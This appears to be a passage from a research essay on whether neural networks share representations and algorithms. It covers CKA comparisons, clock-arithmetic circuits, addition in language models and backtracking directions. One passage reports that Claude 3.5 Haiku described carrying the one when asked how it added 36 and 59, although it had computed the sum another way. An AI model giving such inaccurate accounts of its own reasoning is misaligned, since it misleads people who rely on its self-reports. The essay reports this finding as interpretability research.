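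X is a table with a row for each problem and a column for each number in the first model's representation, after subtracting each column's average. Y is the same for the second model, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose each representation is a single number, and three problems get −1, 0 and 1 from one model and −1, −1 and 2 from the other. Then YᵀX is 3, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 6, so CKA is 3²/(2 × 6), or 0.75. Doubling all of one model's numbers would not change the score. A score of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

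| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Mathematics, hard problems | 0.76 |
| Mathematics, easy problems | 0.89 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. Their main evidence is a drop in CKA, a measure of representational similarity, from 0.875 to 0.274. They placed the "decision" at the first layer from which a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly, but the answer isn't necessarily fixed at that layer. The drop also seems to depend on dividing the layers this way, because elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

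Another possible reason for the drop near the output is that two networks can do the same abstract work but have to express it in different words. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on artificial languages that shared abstract rules of grammar but had their own words and low-level rules. The best way to predict the next word in such a language is to work up from the words to the abstract content, then back down to a particular word. The networks represented a sentence and its translation most similarly in the middle layers and less similarly near the output. Usama and Chang's models all worked in English, but different model families divide text into different tokens, which could explain some of the drop.

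Overall, the networks were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, which is surprising because a shared model of reality should make them most alike on the problems they get right. Usama and Chang suggest that when a model can't solve a problem, its attention spreads thinly over the whole text, so models have less room to differ. They found more diffuse attention on harder problems, but this is only a correlation. The effect also varies a lot by subject. Similarity was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday events, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average about 0.02, much less than the 0.067 for all the problems together.

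Mathematics may be the exception because few methods of arithmetic work, so models that succeed have to do similar things. Usama and Chang offer this explanation but admit they thought of it after seeing the result. It would fit both independent convergence and copying, since schoolbooks all teach much the same few methods. The extra effort models spend on carrying also fits both.

### Untrained networks scored higher

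The last two rows of the table, which matter most for interpreting the rest, show that training made the models less alike by both measures. Untrained models, which can't solve anything, had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Neighbour overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones.

Untrained models probably resemble one another because they share a general design and receive the same text. Even random layers pass on some information about their input, so two problems with similar wording will tend to have similar representations in any such network. A high CKA is therefore no evidence that two models have *learned* the same thing. The CKA of 0.875 before the decision is about what random weights produce.

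The shuffling test doesn't solve this problem. It corrects for agreement that arises by chance, but untrained networks agree because they process the same inputs. Shuffling destroys that agreement along with any that came from learning, so the test can't separate the two. Any claim based on these measures also needs a comparison with untrained networks. The concern is probably smaller when comparing vision models with language models, because pixels and words have little in common until a network has learned what they refer to.

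Usama and Chang slightly overstate their result when they say that their control shows the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. Training could make networks less alike in how they represent wording and more alike in how they represent meaning, and a single score would show only the net result.

They also tested whether models use what they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers would be correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers on average. This suggests that the models mostly don't use that information, though there was little of it to begin with.

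These models were ordinary chat models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, from families such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, not reasoning models that write long traces. The recordings stopped at the end of the question, before a model had written anything. The study therefore does not show whether training models with rewards for correct answers makes their representations more alike, or whether representations that differ at first become more alike as the models write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

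### What shared training text can explain

Even if different networks' representations remained similar after every control, the similarity could come from shared training text. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT, Llama and PaLM models were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, as well as on Wikipedia and books.

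To find out how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and varied how much of their training data overlapped. More shared data generally made the networks more alike. The researchers then kept the data fixed and varied the task. Every picture contained a shape and a digit in some colour, and each network had to report one, two or all three of these features. Networks that had to report more of the same features were more alike, and sharing both data and tasks had the strongest effect. Li and colleagues mostly used CKA, but they compared networks of the same design, so a shared design can't explain why some pairs were more alike than others.

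This supports part of the Platonic hypothesis, in which shared tasks are one proposed cause of convergence. It also means two language models trained to predict the next token on the same web pages should be alike even if no law of intelligence requires it.

Better evidence comes from networks that have no training text in common. Doshi and colleagues trained separate networks on separate artificial languages, and the networks also represented translated sentences similarly in their middle layers. This similarity could not have come from one network's output or from human writing. But the researchers had built the same abstract rules into both languages. The experiment therefore shows that networks can find a structure their data share, but not where such a structure comes from in real data. Human languages may share a structure because they describe the same world, or because people everywhere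 divide up the world in similar ways. In the second case, a network that found the structure would be learning about people. Networks that learn to predict moving scenes depend less on human descriptions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among them, though their design limits it.

Philosophical critics doubt that similarity between networks is any evidence about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that a statistical model of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, and a convincing test would have to measure what a system can do with its representations. The usual measures don't do this, because they compare only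 how each network positions inputs relative to one another.

Similarity between networks' representations is evidence mainly against the view that machine minds vary randomly, and only for the broad categories on which networks agree. The other three answers all predict this similarity, and it doesn't show which algorithms the networks use.

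## The algorithms found inside trained networks

Two networks can represent numbers in the same way and still add them by different steps. To find those steps, researchers have to study the networks' internal computations, which is called mechanistic interpretability. This research gives the most direct evidence about a machine's algorithms, though most of it concerns very simple tasks, of which addition is the best understood.

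### Finding the steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they prompted it with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". It could have memorised the sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The researchers first looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable things, such as Texas. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million features that are easier to label. They then traced which features strengthened which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", though the model also used a shortcut that skipped Texas.

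Finally, they changed the features and watched the output. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They needed this test because the steps they had traced might have existed only in the imitation.

Lindsey and colleagues found the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that such tracing is still laborious and covers only individual examples.

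### Adding on a clock

Researchers can explain small networks much more completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn even that 8 comes after 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible sums and soon memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it could also do the rest.

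It had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which here are about −0.87 and −0.50 for 7, and −0.50 and −0.87 for 8. Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

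sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network never computes 15 and then subtracts 12.

To choose an answer, the network scores every hour by the cosine of the gap between that hour's angle and 90°. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87. To separate 3 from its neighbors, the network uses several circles at once, each with a different angle per hour. On a circle with 150° per hour, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Over both circles, hour 3 totals 2 and hours 2 and 4 total 0. The next-highest total is 1, for hours 1 and 5.

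The 113-hour network used five circles. Its accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five, and improved slightly when they removed traces of all the others. This is about the strongest evidence one can get that a network uses a particular algorithm. The network had no human text to copy, and people don't do clock arithmetic by multiplying cosines, so its algorithm is both original and alien. In this small but clear case, people and a machine solved the same problem by different methods.

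### Clocks, pizzas and shuffled cards

The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a network can do with its attention mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a network whose attention could not vary with the input, and concluded that it instead averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is on the same line through the centre as the midpoint of 1 and 2, and both pairs add up to 3 on a clock, since 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. The network therefore only has to identify which line a midpoint is on, which is like identifying a pair of opposite slices of a pizza.

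This method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With w as the angle per hour, the two methods score a possible answer c as follows:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles helps here too. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks seemed to use neither.

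In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine operations such as shuffles. Given two shuffles of five cards, for example, a network had to find the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one and then the other. The researchers concluded that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Rotations can also be written as matrices, so the clock method is a special case. Each such set of operations has a short list of basic matrix forms. The networks always used forms from this list, but which forms they used, how many, and in what order they learned them depended on the random starting weights.

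Later work cast doubt even on this shared family. Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same shuffles and found neurons that sort the shuffles into subsets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) points out that this sorting would give perfect accuracy only under further conditions, which the team had not explicitly checked.

### Whether the variants are one algorithm

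More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these methods have much in common. They compare the methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply than a remainder does, and the right answer is the one that all the groups support. They found this pattern in networks of several designs, with one to four layers.

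In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the points for all possible sums formed nearly the same disc, the shape the pizza method predicts. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A network that received its two numbers side by side, without adding or averaging them first, produced a doughnut instead. The disc is a flattened version of this doughnut, so they count all these networks as variations on one solution.

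*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) may change that conclusion. It applied Zhong and colleagues' measure, which is high when a network's support for the right answer doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues' clock had scored 0.85 and their pizza 0.17. The new networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990 under every learning rule tested, so they don't share the pizza's dependence on that distance. They could still be doughnuts rather than clocks, since the doughnut network doesn't depend on it either.

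Much of the disagreement is about how detailed a description of an algorithm should be. All the clock-arithmetic networks place numbers on circles and combine the results from several circles. They differ in whether numbers on opposite sides of a circle are harder to add. Psychologists would use this kind of difference to tell two methods apart in people.

The task alone doesn't force networks to learn even the part of the algorithm they share. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that frequencies, each corresponding to one circle, compete within every neuron during training, and the one that happened to start out strongest and best aligned wins. Each neuron gives a noisy answer, but in a large enough network the errors cancel, as in a vote. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves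 that a lone neuron need not settle on a single frequency. Any law here would therefore apply to large enough networks trained in a certain way, which favours the answer that machines share a cognition unlike ours.

### Sums in language models

Language models have processed many sums done by people, so they could have learned our methods. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps on how these models add. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who belong to one camp, proposed in 2025 that mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and add them by a version of the clock method. A helix is shaped like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the helix gives its size, and its position around the centre can give its last digit.

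Other researchers, including Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, hold that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method. One neuron might favour answers between 90 and 100 and another answers that end in 5, so both would support 95. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that Nikankin's team linked wrong answers to weaker support from such neurons. The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 is also tuned to one position on a circle of ten.

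Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer from the rough sizes of the two numbers. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people, but it used a method that nobody had taught it.

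Some studies find evidence that models carry when they add. *Addition in Four Movements* cites work that traced carries through models with about 7 billion weights. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers carries from mistakes. A digit that is one too low probably means the model lost a carry, and a digit that is one too high probably means it added a carry that wasn't there. Models may use something closer to column addition for long sums than for short ones.

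*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model mixing human and machine methods. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, questions such as which month is six months after August. The model added 6 to 8, August's number, and then converted 14 into February, although it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six steps around it. When the researchers copied the relevant activity into an ordinary sum, the model's output was 14 and never a month. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, copying its activity produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time, so in those cases the mistake came later, in the conversion to a month.

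In one model, the same 28 neurons added months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Clusters of these neurons each located the sum on a circle with a period such as 2, 5 or 10. Those periods suit numbers written in base ten, a human convention, so the model must have picked them up from human text. With months, the model also added first and adjusted for the 12-month cycle afterwards, as many people would. The circles need another explanation, because networks that never processed any text use them too. So in this model, copying seems to explain part of the mechanism, and the way networks learn seems to explain another part.

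### How people add

People also use more than one method to add. Adults recall small sums from memory, count upwards, or change a sum into an easier one, for example by working out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1. They also use the rough size and simple properties of the answer. Krueger and Hallford reported in 1984 that people reject a wrong sum faster if it is odd when the right answer is even, or the reverse. In 1999, Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual people new sums in one of their languages. When tested in the other language, the volunteers were slower at the exact sums but equally good at approximate ones. This suggests that people have separate ways of finding exact and rough answers.

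Haiku's two paths resemble methods people also use: estimating the answer roughly and looking at the last digit. But people mostly use these to check an answer they got in some other way, whereas Haiku combined them to produce the answer in a single pass.

Researchers also have more direct evidence about models than about people. They can switch off a neuron in Llama and repeat the same sum, but for people they have mainly response times, errors and self-reports. Self-reports can mislead, as Haiku's did when it described carrying the one. People can't report how they get 15 from 6 and 9 either, and their neurons might also combine many small clues.

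A reasoning model may also use both kinds of method when it writes out a long sum. Its trace can follow the school procedure column by column, while the model finds each digit the way Haiku did. It would then resemble people in its written steps, but the computation behind each digit might be very unlike theirs.

### Circuits for checking

Checking and backtracking are more typical of reasoning models than arithmetic is. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on the number game Countdown, using the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model tried one combination after another and labelled each as a failure or a success. Of its 576 attention heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when the model found a correct solution. Switching off as few as three of them stopped the model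 from recognising that it had succeeded.

Lee and colleagues found similar parts in the same model before reinforcement learning, and in a larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They don't claim to have found the full circuit, since switching off other sets of heads had the same effect. Countdown also makes checking unusually easy, because the model only has to compare its result with a number in the question.

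Models' checks on worked solutions can be just as shallow, and separately built models can converge on the same shortcut. *The Validation Gap* (2025) identified attention heads in four small models, from three developers, that respond to whether the result of a calculation matches the final answer. As a result, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports, models often accept a wrong calculation as long as the stated numbers agree with each other.

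Training a model to reason at length seems to teach it to backtrack by giving a new use to a pattern it already had. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, meaning a pattern that researchers can add to a model's activity to push its behaviour one way. Adding this direction to a reasoning model built from Llama made it backtrack, but adding it to the pretrained model had no such effect. This fits the training experiments in which reward strengthened only habits that a model already had.

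*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature that appears to represent reasoning may respond only to words such as "wait", which are common in reasoning traces and rare elsewhere.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, avoided it by starting from confidence. They compared three models with 32 billion weights: Olmo 3, Qwen 3, and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In 84% to 89% of attempts, a model only ever proposed one answer, yet it proposed that answer five to nine times on average before stopping. After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and then computed

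v = average activity when confidence was high − average activity when it was low.

Adding v made all three models more likely to stop, and subtracting it made them backtrack more. When the researchers added v from the middle of a trace onwards, Olmo made about six fewer further proposals, Qwen two fewer and the distilled model four fewer, with little loss of accuracy. A second direction, extracted directly from the difference between stopping and continuing, also controlled backtracking but barely changed the confidence ratings, so v probably does more than control whether a model writes "wait".

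Without intervention, the strength of v in a model's activity correlated with stopping for Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but not at all for the distilled model. Olmo and Qwen had been trained with reinforcement learning, while the distilled model had only imitated traces. Distillation also seems to weaken the match between trace length and human response times, so a model trained by imitation may learn to write what looks like careful reasoning without learning the signal that should guide it. Three models are too few to establish this, and two of them come from the Qwen family. Cheng and colleagues also caution that adding a direction can control backtracking even if the model doesn't normally rely on it.

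It makes sense for any solver that can't look up the answer to keep working until it is confident enough, and people also recheck answers they are unsure of. A model can also revise its answer without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that reasons without words settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of questions. In 72% of those switches, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance.

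### Explanations that miss the errors

A good account of an algorithm should predict its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested existing explanations of language models this way and found that they often failed to reproduce the models' wrong answers, even when they reproduced the right ones. Such an explanation may have left out the steps that would distinguish one method from another.

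A model may also have more than one way of doing the same thing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a shift in the field from looking for the smallest circuit behind a behaviour to looking for families of circuits that would each account for it. A model with a human-like circuit may therefore also have an alien one for the same behaviour, just as Haiku had both a route through Texas and a shortcut.

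As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, researchers tend to find what they have names for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that separately trained networks could converge on a distinction that people cannot adequately describe. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) may offer a way round this with a method that estimates whether two models work the same way without first working out how either one works. The method has so far been tested on toy networks and pretrained language models.
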